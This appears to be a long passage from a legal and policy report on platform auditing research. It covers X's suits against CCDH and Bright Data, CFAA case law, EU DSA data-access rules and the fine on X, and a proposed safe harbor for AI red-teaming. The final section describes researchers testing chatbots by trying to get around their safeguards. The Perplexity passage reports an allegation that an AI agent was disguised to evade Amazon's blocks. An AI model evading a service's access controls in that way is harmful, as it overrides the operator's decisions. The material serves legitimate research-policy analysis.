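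CCDH's other source was Brandwatch, a company that licenses data from X and lets paying customers search it. CCDH was not a customer, but X alleged that the European Climate Foundation, which was, had shared its login with CCDH since at least early 2021. CCDH cited Brandwatch data in a report that blamed twelve people for almost two-thirds of anti-vaccine content on social media, and in an article disputing Musk's claim that hate speech had declined. *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) recounts these events as X alleged them, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

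X said that at least eight advertisers paused their spending after seeing CCDH's publications and at least five put planned campaigns on hold. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required showing that CCDH published false statements and either knew they were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. X instead made four claims. It accused CCDH of breaking its contract with X by scraping, and of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against unauthorized access to computers, by using the borrowed login. The other two claims, which largely overlapped, were that CCDH had interfered with Brandwatch's contract with X.

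### Why the judge dismissed each claim

Judge Charles Breyer wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." California has an anti-SLAPP law against such suits (SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation"). If a claim arises from speech on a public issue, the judge strikes it unless the plaintiff shows early on that it has a reasonable chance of winning. Breyer held that the law also protects gathering data for a report. The law covers only state-law claims, so he assessed the federal CFAA claim under the ordinary rules for dismissal.

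The contract claim failed because X could not recover the damages it sought. Under California law, a company can recover only losses that both sides could have foreseen when they made the contract. In 2019 CCDH could not have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter, reinstate banned accounts and lose advertisers over a report about those accounts. Breyer also relied on the First Amendment, which prevents a plaintiff from using another type of claim to collect damages for harm to its reputation without meeting the strict requirements of defamation. X's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that X alleged no damages that it would have suffered if CCDH had scraped the tweets and then discarded them.

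X offered to add other costs, including the time its engineers had spent investigating the scraping and building defenses against it, but Breyer refused. The tweets were public, and CCDH had named the tool and the number of tweets in its report, so he saw little to investigate. He also found it implausible that collecting 9,615 tweets could have harmed X's systems.

To sue under the CFAA, a company must have lost at least $5,000. X counted the cost of its internal investigation and its lawyers' fees toward that amount. Breyer ruled that the loss must come from technological harm, such as corrupted files. CCDH had altered nothing, and X alleged in its complaint that the data was on Brandwatch's servers.

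The interference claims failed partly because X did not allege that CCDH had made Brandwatch do anything. Any failure by Brandwatch to secure the data would have come before CCDH logged in. X also sought damages for the same advertising losses, which the First Amendment again barred.

In its motion, CCDH (2024) argued that X had not shown a breach of its terms and that enforcing a ban on scraping in this case would violate public policy. Breyer ruled without deciding either point, or whether using a borrowed password counts as unauthorized access. His ruling stopped X from collecting these particular damages, but it did not give researchers a right to scrape.

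### The arguments on appeal

X's best argument relies on *Cohen v. Cowles Media*, a 1991 Supreme Court case. Newspapers had promised a source confidentiality and then printed his name, and he lost his job. The Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the newspapers from a claim over the broken promise. X says it too wants compensation for economic losses after a broken promise. X describes its case as one about data security in which "the First Amendment simply does not apply," according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*. In its reply brief, quoted by MLex (2024), X accused Judge Breyer of turning a "vanilla" contract claim into a defamation claim that X had never made.

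CCDH answers that the newspapers broke their promise by publishing the name, so the publication was itself the breach. X alleges a breach by scraping, but the advertisers left because of what the report said, not because of the scraping. If X could recover those losses from CCDH, any company could ban scraping in its terms and then sue its critics for losses caused by accurate criticism.

X has a stronger case for its investigation costs than for its advertising losses. In an earlier case, anti-abortion activists used false identities to secretly record Planned Parenthood staff, and the Ninth Circuit let Planned Parenthood recover the cost of extra security. The organization would probably have needed that security even if the activists had never published the recordings. The CFAA's definition of loss also includes the cost of "responding to an offense." The borrowed login helps X because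 the Brandwatch database, unlike the tweets, was not open to everyone. But the servers belonged to another company, so X still has to explain what harm it was responding to.

*Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which the ACLU filed jointly with the Knight Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), asks the court to go further than Breyer did. California courts can refuse to enforce a contract if public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it, and the brief argues that they should do so when a company uses a scraping ban against journalists or researchers working in the public interest. This would protect researchers even when the company could prove its losses, but courts would have to decide whose work qualifies.

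Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that, at the September hearing, one judge questioned X's theory of contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information.

Even if CCDH wins, later auditors may be less well protected. Anyone who accepts X's terms today knows about Musk's policies and X's lawsuits, so it would be harder to call X's losses unforeseeable. In November 2024, X also revised its terms to set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses more than a million in a day. If courts enforce this, X may not have to prove what the scraping cost. The 9,615 tweets CCDH collected were far below that limit, as were the posts that agents read in the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues. The same revision sent disputes to courts in Texas, where the federal appeals court has refused to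 apply the state's anti-SLAPP law in federal cases. X had already sued another nonprofit, Media Matters, in Texas in 2023 over a report about advertisements appearing next to neo-Nazi posts.

### Whether breaking terms of service is a crime

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984 to combat hacking. It prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access." It is mainly a criminal law, so if breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorized access, an auditor could face prosecution as well as a lawsuit.

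In 2016 Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper first classified audit methods, challenged the law along with three other researchers and a media company. The researchers wanted to test housing and job websites for discrimination, and some planned to create fictitious accounts, which the sites' terms prohibited. The plaintiffs, represented by the ACLU, argued that prosecuting the researchers for breaching those terms would violate the First Amendment.

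In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), Judge John Bates rejected most of the claims but let two researchers, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, continue with their free-speech challenge. He read the CFAA narrowly enough that scraping and the use of bots generally fell outside it, but thought it might cover the fictitious accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), he concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms is not, by itself, a crime under the CFAA. The planned research was therefore legal under that law, so he dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the research.

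An audit of X published in 2026 cites *Sandvig* as allowing researchers to break terms of service, which is too broad a reading. The 2020 ruling concerned criminal liability under one law. The government was the defendant, so Bates did not decide whether a website could sue a researcher for breach of contract or close the researcher's account. A ruling by one trial judge also does not bind other courts. Researchers can reasonably cite *Sandvig* only as evidence that opening fake accounts on a public website is not a federal crime.

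The Supreme Court adopted a similarly narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database, using his valid login. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use that part of the database, whatever his purpose. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but in a footnote it declined to decide whether only technical barriers can close the gate or whether a contract or policy can too. Breyer relied on the opinion's passage about technological harm to dismiss X's CFAA claim.

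In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit applied the law to scraping. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which workers might leave. When LinkedIn ordered it to stop, hiQ sued to keep its access. In 2022 the court upheld a preliminary injunction in hiQ's favor, reasoning that someone who scrapes pages open to everyone probably does not access them "without authorization." The court worried that companies could otherwise create "information monopolies" from data they did not own.

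hiQ eventually lost, however. Later in 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement through its scraping and its contractors' use of false identities. hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it. A scraper can therefore have a good defense under the CFAA and still owe money for breach of contract.

### When copyright law overrides the contract

Another lawsuit by X produced a different defense against contract claims. In 2023 X sued Bright Data, which sells scraping tools and data it scrapes from websites. Judge William Alsup dismissed the case in May 2024, holding that federal copyright law overrode X's attempt to prohibit copying by contract. Under this doctrine, called preemption, federal law overrides state laws that would undermine it, including the contract law that makes terms of service enforceable.

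The law firm Skadden (2024) describes the three conflicts that Alsup found. X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive license, so X had no right to exclude others from copying them. A ban on all copying would prevent fair use, which copyright law allows. It would also let X control material that copyright does not protect, such as very short comments. This last point might also help someone who scrapes prices, since copyright does not protect bare facts.

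The defense is promising but untested. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a blog post that welcomed the ruling, acknowledges that very few courts have used this form of preemption in scraping cases and that the Ninth Circuit has repeatedly rejected a more common form as a defense to contract claims. Skadden adds that the result might have been different if X had owned the posts or held an exclusive license. Alsup also did not rule out claims that serve a separate interest, such as privacy.

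In November 2024, Judge Alsup let part of *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* resume. He distinguished between copying data and gaining access to X's computers, and the claims about copying remained barred (Alsup, 2024). He compared Bright Data to a historian who takes only the quotations and raw facts from another historian's manuscript. The other historian may feel cheated, but copyright law does not protect the effort of collecting that material.

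X's claims about access could proceed because X now described the burden on its servers in detail. It alleged that scrapers accounted for 3% to 5% of its total traffic but up to 99% of the requests to some parts of the site, and that it spent more than $100 million a year on extra capacity. It also alleged that Bright Data must have used fake accounts and millions of changing internet addresses to get around its limits. Alsup found these allegations plausible without deciding whether they were true. He also allowed a new CFAA claim, but only because Bright Data had not opposed it at that stage.

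*X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping* (MLex, June 2025) reported that the two companies had agreed in principle to settle. An appeals court is therefore unlikely to review either ruling.

Alsup's distinction matters for the choice of audit method. A scraping audit that saves public pages without logging in has several defenses. In January 2024 another judge held that Meta's terms did not prohibit scraping public data while logged out, according to Proskauer, the law firm that represented Bright Data. But staying logged out doesn't free an auditor from every contract. Skadden points out that terms in an inconspicuous link can still bind a visitor who actually knows about them. Professional platform auditors usually know about the terms.

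A sock-puppet audit carries more legal risk because it needs accounts, often with invented details. Morosini and colleagues disguised their accounts on X, which resembles, on a tiny scale, some of what X accused Bright Data of doing. The small scale is a real defense to a claim about overloaded servers, but not to a complaint that the accounts were false.

### How Facebook shut out researchers whose volunteers had consented

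A platform can close an account without going to court. New York University's Ad Observatory depended on Ad Observer, the browser extension that copied political advertisements from the Facebook pages of about 16,000 volunteers. The extension also recorded Facebook's explanation of why each person saw an advertisement, which helped researchers study how campaigns chose their audiences.

In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, Facebook demanded that the project stop, but the researchers refused. On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others connected with the project. They also lost access to Facebook's advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, which disrupted research unrelated to the extension.

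Facebook argued that the volunteers could consent only for themselves, while the extension also collected information about people who had not installed it. This concern was weaker than it would be for an extension that reads a whole feed, because many of those people were advertisers named on public advertisements. Mozilla reviewed the extension's code and said it did not collect personal posts or information about friends.

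Facebook also cited its privacy settlement with the FTC. Two days later Sam Levine, a senior official at the agency, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook did not restore the accounts. It could still rely on its own terms of service, and the volunteers' consent gave the researchers no right to stay on the platform.

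### When an AI agent uses someone else's account

Ad Observer copied what volunteers saw as they browsed. An AI agent could log in to a volunteer's account and carry out the audit itself, for example by checking the same grocery prices every day. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity concerns shopping, not research, but it raises the question of whose permission such an agent needs.

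Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, and sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. It alleged that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer and should have the customer's rights.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found that Comet likely had permission from customers to enter their accounts, but not from Amazon. Later that month, the Ninth Circuit paused the injunction while it considered the matter. In April, groups that had supported CCDH asked the court to reverse Chesney's decision. The ACLU and the Knight Institute filed *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), and EFF filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic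 Frontier Foundation* (2026) with the support of Mozilla and the Alliance for Responsible Data Collection.

Perplexity's main obstacle is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and it accessed Facebook with its users' permission. The court held that this permission was no longer enough once Facebook sent a letter ordering the company to stop. Breaking Facebook's terms would not by itself have violated the CFAA, but continuing to access the site after the letter did.

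Under that rule, researchers who send an agent into volunteers' accounts could face a CFAA claim if they continue after the platform tells them to stop. They would have a better argument if the agent visited only pages open to anyone, as in *hiQ*. An extension that saves what a volunteer has already loaded is also easier to defend, because it makes no requests of its own to the platform's computers.

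Chesney's ruling also suggests that auditors should not rely too heavily on Breyer's treatment of losses. She counted the hours Amazon's employees spent building tools to block Comet toward the required $5,000 in losses. The two rulings can be reconciled, since Amazon was defending its own servers, while X could not block anyone from Brandwatch's servers. But if an agent enters accounts on the platform itself, the platform could easily spend $5,000 on employees' time responding to it.

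### How far legal threats deter research

Reported cases cover only researchers who went ahead with their studies. The best figures on those who did not go ahead are from a 2023 survey of 167 academics and other researchers, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California cited in its CCDH ruling. Respondents reported more than 100 studies of X that had been canceled, stalled or diverted. Over half said they feared X would sue them over their findings or their use of data.

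According to Reuters, which first reported the survey, 30 projects had been canceled, 47 had stalled, 27 had moved to another platform and 47 were continuing. About 69% of these 151 projects had therefore been disrupted in some way.

The survey is good evidence that fear of a lawsuit was common among researchers who study X, but weak evidence of how often that fear stopped or changed their work. X had ended free access to its API earlier in 2023, and many projects could not afford the new prices, so a researcher who feared a lawsuit might have canceled a study only because of the price. People whose work had suffered may also have been more likely to respond to the survey.

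A lawsuit like X's deters research even if the defendant wins. CCDH won at the first stage but is still waiting for a final decision more than three years after X sued. The Knight First Amendment Institute said after the dismissal that X's suit had threatened such research with "ruinous liability." A university or small nonprofit considering a similar project has to budget for lawyers even if it expects to win.

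Researchers who are not American citizens may also be refused a visa because of their work. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the State Department had told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety. Officials could refuse applicants they considered responsible for censoring Americans. A researcher who reports that a platform recommends hateful posts might reasonably worry about being refused on these grounds, since critics often call such reports demands for censorship.

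On December 23, the department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressuring American platforms to suppress speech. One was Imran Ahmed, the British head of CCDH, who lived in Washington as a lawful permanent resident and could therefore face deportation. Ahmed sued, and on December 25 Judge Vernon Broderick in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him. The order did not decide whether the policy was lawful, and it did not cover the other four, who were outside the country. They were two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse, the head of the Global Disinformation Index, and Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the European Union's law on online platforms.

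## The European fine on X and researchers' right to public data

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the law that Breton championed, gives researchers a right to obtain some of a platform's data, which the American rulings on scraping did not. On December 5, 2025, the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, fined X €120 million for violating it, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. This was the Commission's first decision that a company had broken the DSA.

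### Which data researchers can request

Article 40 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as "very large" because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Paragraph 12 covers public data and paragraph 4 covers non-public data.

| | Paragraph 12 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whatever is publicly accessible on the service, in real time where technically possible | Non-public data, such as internal documents or records of what a platform recommended to people |
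| Who decides on an application | The company | A national regulator |
| Must applicants belong to a research organization? | No | Yes |
| Fully in effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Under both paragraphs, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and request only what they need. They must also use the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, a vague term that includes illegal content and threats to elections, fundamental rights, children and mental health. Under paragraph 4, they can also study whether a company's measures against those risks work.

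Paragraph 4 is harder to use. Applicants have to name the data they want without knowing what the company collects, as Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. Most decisions fall to the Irish regulator because most large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference talk that regulators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using paragraph 4 to investigate Google's AI summaries, though they may have meant an application still under review.

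### How X treated applicants

The Commission's reasoning became public in January 2026, when the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee published a partly redacted copy and called it a "secret censorship decision." Marsh and Seiling (2026), who work on researchers' access to data, analyze the text in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Pingen (2026) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the rest of the fine was for misleading users with paid blue checkmarks and keeping an inadequate public archive of advertisements.

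For five months after paragraph 12 took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. It told the Commission that three employees worked on applications part-time. X repeatedly took more than a month to reply, while giving applicants two weeks to answer its questions. It often asked for more detail on one point and then rejected the application because of a different one. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%.

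X's reasons for rejecting applicants are better evidence of whether it broke the law than its low acceptance rate, since many of the applicants could have been unqualified. The committee also blacked out most of the other figures, so readers can't tell whether the 4.7% rate was typical.

X rejected researchers outside the EU, citing data protection. The Commission replied that the research must concern risks in the EU but the researcher can live anywhere. It added that X is responsible for following European privacy law when it sends data abroad. It also found that a company may not reject someone who applies under paragraph 12 just because they lack an institutional affiliation.

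X steered rejected applicants toward its paid API, and even those it accepted got only the access any customer could buy for $5,000 a month. The Commission concluded that charging researchers for access, particularly when they have no free alternative, unlawfully restricts their use of public data. It also found X's limits on the amount of data too strict, but found no violation in how long access lasted.

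The main legal dispute was over the requirement that researchers use the data "solely" for research that "contributes" to understanding systemic risks in the EU. X took this to mean that a project must be directly and exclusively about such risks, and about X's own systems rather than how people use them. Marsh and Seiling imagine an American researcher who studies covert influence campaigns by collecting posts about elections in many countries, some of them in the EU. X could have rejected the project because it focused on users' behavior, included posts about other countries, or because of the researcher's location.

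The Commission found this reading too narrow. In its view, "solely" restricts what researchers do with the data, and a comparison with other countries can contribute to understanding a European risk. By that reasoning, the team that audited TikTok during the American election could have requested data about that election under paragraph 12 if its purpose was to understand a threat to European elections.

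### Scraping and invented accounts

X's terms of service also banned researchers from scraping. The Commission found such a ban "in direct contradiction" with paragraph 12. It added that eligible researchers don't have to ask permission before they scrape, because waiting for an answer could cause the "undue delay" that the law forbids. Marsh and Seiling note that X may still detect and block these researchers, who would then have to show that they qualify before continuing.

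This gives researchers a stronger position than they have in the United States, but it may not cover every kind of audit. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), which used automated accounts, argues that paragraph 12 permits researchers studying systemic risks to use such accounts even when a platform's terms forbid them. The posts in a feed are usually public, which supports that argument. But the selection a platform makes for one account is harder to call public, and Seiling and colleagues list personalized recommendation histories as non-public data. A platform could therefore argue that paragraph 12 protects researchers who collect posts but not those who create a persona to see how the feed responds. The Commission's statements about scraping don't clearly settle the matter.

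### X's appeal

X's companies, Musk's company X.AI Holdings, and Musk himself each challenged the decision in the EU's courts on February 16, 2026 (Heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*). X denies the violations. It argues that the Commission misread the law and systematically violated X's right to defend itself, which X says suggests "prosecutorial bias" (GB News' *Elon Musk's X takes EU to court over £105m censorship fine*). ADF International, an advocacy group that supports the appeal, calls the DSA a censorship law in its statement *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). That description doesn't fit the data-access finding, which requires X to let researchers collect posts but doesn't require it to remove any.

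In September the US government applied to join the case on X's side. It objects to the Commission's treatment of Musk and his separate companies as jointly responsible for the fine, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). Accepting only that argument might change who has to pay, but it wouldn't affect researchers' rights. Researchers have more to lose if the court accepts X's reading of the law. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which represents researchers, has also asked to take part in the case.

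The Commission said it had a solid case and would defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The appeal was still pending in late September.

### What X has promised to change

X had 90 working days to propose a remedy for its treatment of researchers. In July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan, under which X will process applications faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and state in its terms that they are not contractually prohibited from scraping it. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit of the changes.

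The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had advised in June that the plan was insufficient. It considered the changes partially adequate but objected to how X proposed to have them audited. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

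X has promised to stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape, but it will not grant them permission, as Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. If a qualified researcher collected public posts and X's software closed her account as a suspected bot, X would have no claim against her for breaking a ban on scraping, but the promise would not oblige X to reopen the account. She would have to rely on Article 40 of the DSA instead, and persuade X, the Commission or a court that she qualifies.

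In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) worries that X proposed the plan only to avoid daily fines and will drop it if the appeal succeeds. He also cites a public tracker that collects researchers' correspondence with platforms and recorded no case of X granting direct access. Researchers contribute voluntarily, so the tracker can't provide a reliable acceptance rate. New applications after January will be a better test of the plan.

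### A German court enforces the right directly

The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023, so researchers will have waited about three years by the time X has to comply. Someone studying an election can't wait that long. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a nonprofit that studies online debate around elections, went to court instead.

Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who work for DRI and the legal nonprofit that helped it sue, describe the lawsuits in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. DRI lost its first case, about data on German elections, because it had waited too long to ask for an urgent order. German courts usually expect such a request within a month or two. When DRI later applied for data on Hungary's 2026 election, it set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

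A regional court in Berlin ruled that it had no jurisdiction because companies must normally be sued where they are based, and X is based in Ireland. Few research budgets would cover a lawsuit there. On February 17, 2026, Berlin's higher regional court overturned that ruling. It treated X's refusal to provide data as a tort, a wrongful act for which European rules let the injured party sue outside the company's home country. The court ordered X to give DRI access to public data through its API, without a quota, until June 30.

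X argued that only individuals can be researchers and that DRI was an activist organization with political aims. The court held that organizations can also qualify and that the activism and political aims X alleged did not disqualify DRI. X also called DRI's data protection plan inadequate but did not say why. The court was satisfied with DRI's account of how it would secure the data and restrict access to authorized staff.

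The ruling matters beyond this election because it treats access as a right that researchers can enforce without waiting for the Commission. But it was issued in an urgent procedure, and other German courts don't have to follow it. DRI's request was also unusually easy to justify, since the DSA names elections among its systemic risks. A researcher studying a less obvious risk could have more trouble showing that the project qualifies, or that it can't wait for an ordinary lawsuit.

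### What official data leaves out

Even researchers who get access may receive incomplete data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) measured the gaps with one artificial account on Instagram and one on TikTok. The Instagram account browsed the Explore feed from July to November 2024, around the American presidential election. The TikTok account browsed the For You feed in January and February 2025, before and just after the German federal election. Software saved every post that reached the browser, along with information that the browser received but did not display. Bekavac and Mayer collected more than 4,000 posts, then looked for them through the research APIs of TikTok and Meta, which owns Instagram.

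They could retrieve about half of the Instagram posts and three quarters of the TikTok posts. Meta's rules excluded 49.35% of the posts the study's Instagram account saw, which is the study's most widely cited figure. Meta had made an account's posts fully available to researchers only if the account had at least 25,000 followers. It has since lowered the minimum twice, and Bekavac and Mayer calculated how much of the same feed each minimum would exclude.

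| Minimum number of followers | When it applied | Posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Until November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | From November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | From November 2025 | 2.47% |

The 49.35% figure therefore reflects a rule that Meta no longer uses, but it still shows how much a company can hide by deciding for itself which posts count as public. Instagram's algorithm had recommended all these posts to an account with no personal connection to the people who posted them, so the smaller accounts' posts seem no less public than the others.

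Many of the missing TikTok posts had probably disappeared from the platform. When the researchers checked in early March, 23.3% of all the TikTok posts in the study were no longer online, close to the share they couldn't get through the API. Some of the posts that had gone had been played more than a million times. Among political posts, 46% were gone, compared with 21% of the others. Those rates imply that only about a tenth of the posts were political, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the difference is real, official data is least complete for the posts that matter most in a study of elections.

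Researchers also receive less information about each post through a platform's API than an ordinary user's browser does. In July 2023, earlier auditors counted 32 parameters, or pieces of information, in TikTok's API and 186 in the data its website sent to a browser, though these figures may be out of date. For one Instagram post, Bekavac and Mayer found 100 parameters in Meta's API and 236 in the browser. These counts probably exaggerate the loss, since some parameters may be of no use to researchers. But judging by their names, some of the missing ones record whether the platform had added a warning, restricted sharing or detected AI-generated content. An auditor would need those to see how the company had treated a post.

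Bekavac and Mayer infer from the companies' rules that stories and live streams are missing too, because posts can take up to two days to appear in TikTok's research API and up to four in Meta's. They relied on the rules because their accounts did not collect either format. Meta also limits researchers to 500,000 comments a week, while one popular post in the Instagram sample had about 3.2 million.

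Researchers can't detect any of these gaps from the API alone, because it doesn't list what it has left out or give a reason when a post is unavailable. A researcher who receives 750 posts can't tell whether users saw 750 or 1,000. Someone has to independently record what users see as they see it, then compare that record with what the API returns. Another test, *TikTok's Research API* (2025), also queried the API for videos that researchers had already encountered by other means. Saved API data is a poor substitute for an independent record because both companies require researchers to delete data on posts that later become unavailable.

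The study used one account on each platform, both set up to follow elections, so it can't show what share of all public posts is missing. It did not test X, but researchers could use the same method to check whether X keeps its promise of "appropriate volumes of data," a phrase the published commitments don't define. Bekavac and Palmieri fear that X's auditor will only confirm that an application form and a fee waiver exist. They note that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of audits required by the DSA.

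In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also violated paragraph 12, because their procedures were burdensome and their tools gave researchers incomplete or unreliable data. A preliminary finding carries no fine. On November 30, 2026, the Commission made promises by Meta legally binding, but these concern how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*) and do not resolve the complaint about researchers' data.

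### The privacy objection

Bekavac and Palmieri disagree with platforms that say a broad definition of public data would expose their users. They argue that X was already selling equivalent data through its paid API, and that other companies sell social media data to corporations. If X considers the data safe to sell, it has little basis for calling the same data too sensitive for researchers who have to meet security requirements.

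That is a good answer to X but a weaker one to its users. Someone who posted about an illness may object to either a corporate customer or a researcher having the post. Removing names helps protect users in some studies but ruins others, such as one that traces a network of fake accounts. In those studies, researchers need to protect users in other ways, such as the limits on staff access that the Berlin court accepted.

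Deleted posts are the hardest case. Bekavac and Mayer want researchers to have access to everything a platform has recommended to strangers, even if it later disappears. This would preserve evidence of propaganda that a platform removed after millions of people had seen it, but also an embarrassing video that a teenager posted and then deleted. A rule could preserve posts that the platform removed but not those that users deleted themselves, though propagandists could then destroy the evidence by deleting their own posts.

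### Whether the law covers chatbots

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so as of early December 2026, researchers can't yet use Article 40 to demand ChatGPT data from OpenAI.

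It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the obligations will cover. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they say it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate it separately.

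Paragraph 12 may be of limited use here even after January. Anyone can read a post on X, but ChatGPT writes each answer for the person who asked, so little of its data may count as publicly accessible. Paragraph 4 looks more promising. Researchers could use it to request, for example, records of which news sites ChatGPT cites, to study whether it is drawing readers away from some publishers.

A stand-alone chatbot that the Commission has not designated has no obligations under Article 40, but a chatbot inside a designated service is in a different position. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X (Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). Researchers can therefore argue that the rules for X already cover Grok on the platform.

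Audits like those done with Petri require an account that the company won't close, so access to data would not be enough for them either.

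## The proposed safe harbor for researchers who test AI systems

In March 2024, 23 researchers asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their products in good faith, and not to close the testers' accounts without a fair review. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) called the first promise a legal safe harbor and the second a technical one. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo urging Congress to act.

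The Knight Institute had earlier proposed a similar legal safe harbor for journalists and researchers who study social media platforms such as Facebook. It would have protected anyone who followed certain rules, whatever their job or employer. Researchers who study chatbots depend even more on having accounts, because the answers are not public and the company decides who can use the chatbot.

### What each side would promise

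An AI company's usage policy prohibits customers from doing things such as generating hate speech or getting around the model's safeguards. Under the terms of service, the company can close the account of anyone who breaks the policy, or take legal action. Testing whether a chatbot will write hate speech can expose researchers to these penalties, because they have to ask it to write some.

Under the legal safe harbor, the company would waive the terms that forbid such research and treat the work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It would also give up claims under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

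Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. It would offer an appeal and could not restrict a project because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems covered by the company's policy, avoid disrupting the service or harming its users, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a chatbot revealed someone's private data, the researcher would have to stop testing, report the problem immediately and delete every copy.

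The main difficulty with a safe harbor is telling researchers from attackers when both send the same requests. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to identify researchers. Universities and nonprofits could approve them in advance and give them access through the institution's own API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software. The institution would then be responsible for any misuse. Or researchers could register their names, affiliations, topics and schedules before they start. If the company's software flagged an account, staff could check it against the registered plan. They could still suspend the account, but the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

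### What seven developers offered in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of seven developers.

| Developer | Legal protection for researchers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its own discretion | Yes | No | No |
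| Meta | Security research, at its own discretion | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests, but no explicit legal promise | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI was the only company surveyed with both a legal promise and an appeals process. It added model safety research to its promise after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. Google has a safe harbor for security research according to the paper's main text, but not according to its survey.

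Security research usually means looking for ways to break into accounts or steal data. Most of the legal promises therefore didn't cover the problems many chatbot auditors look for, such as racial bias or dangerous advice.

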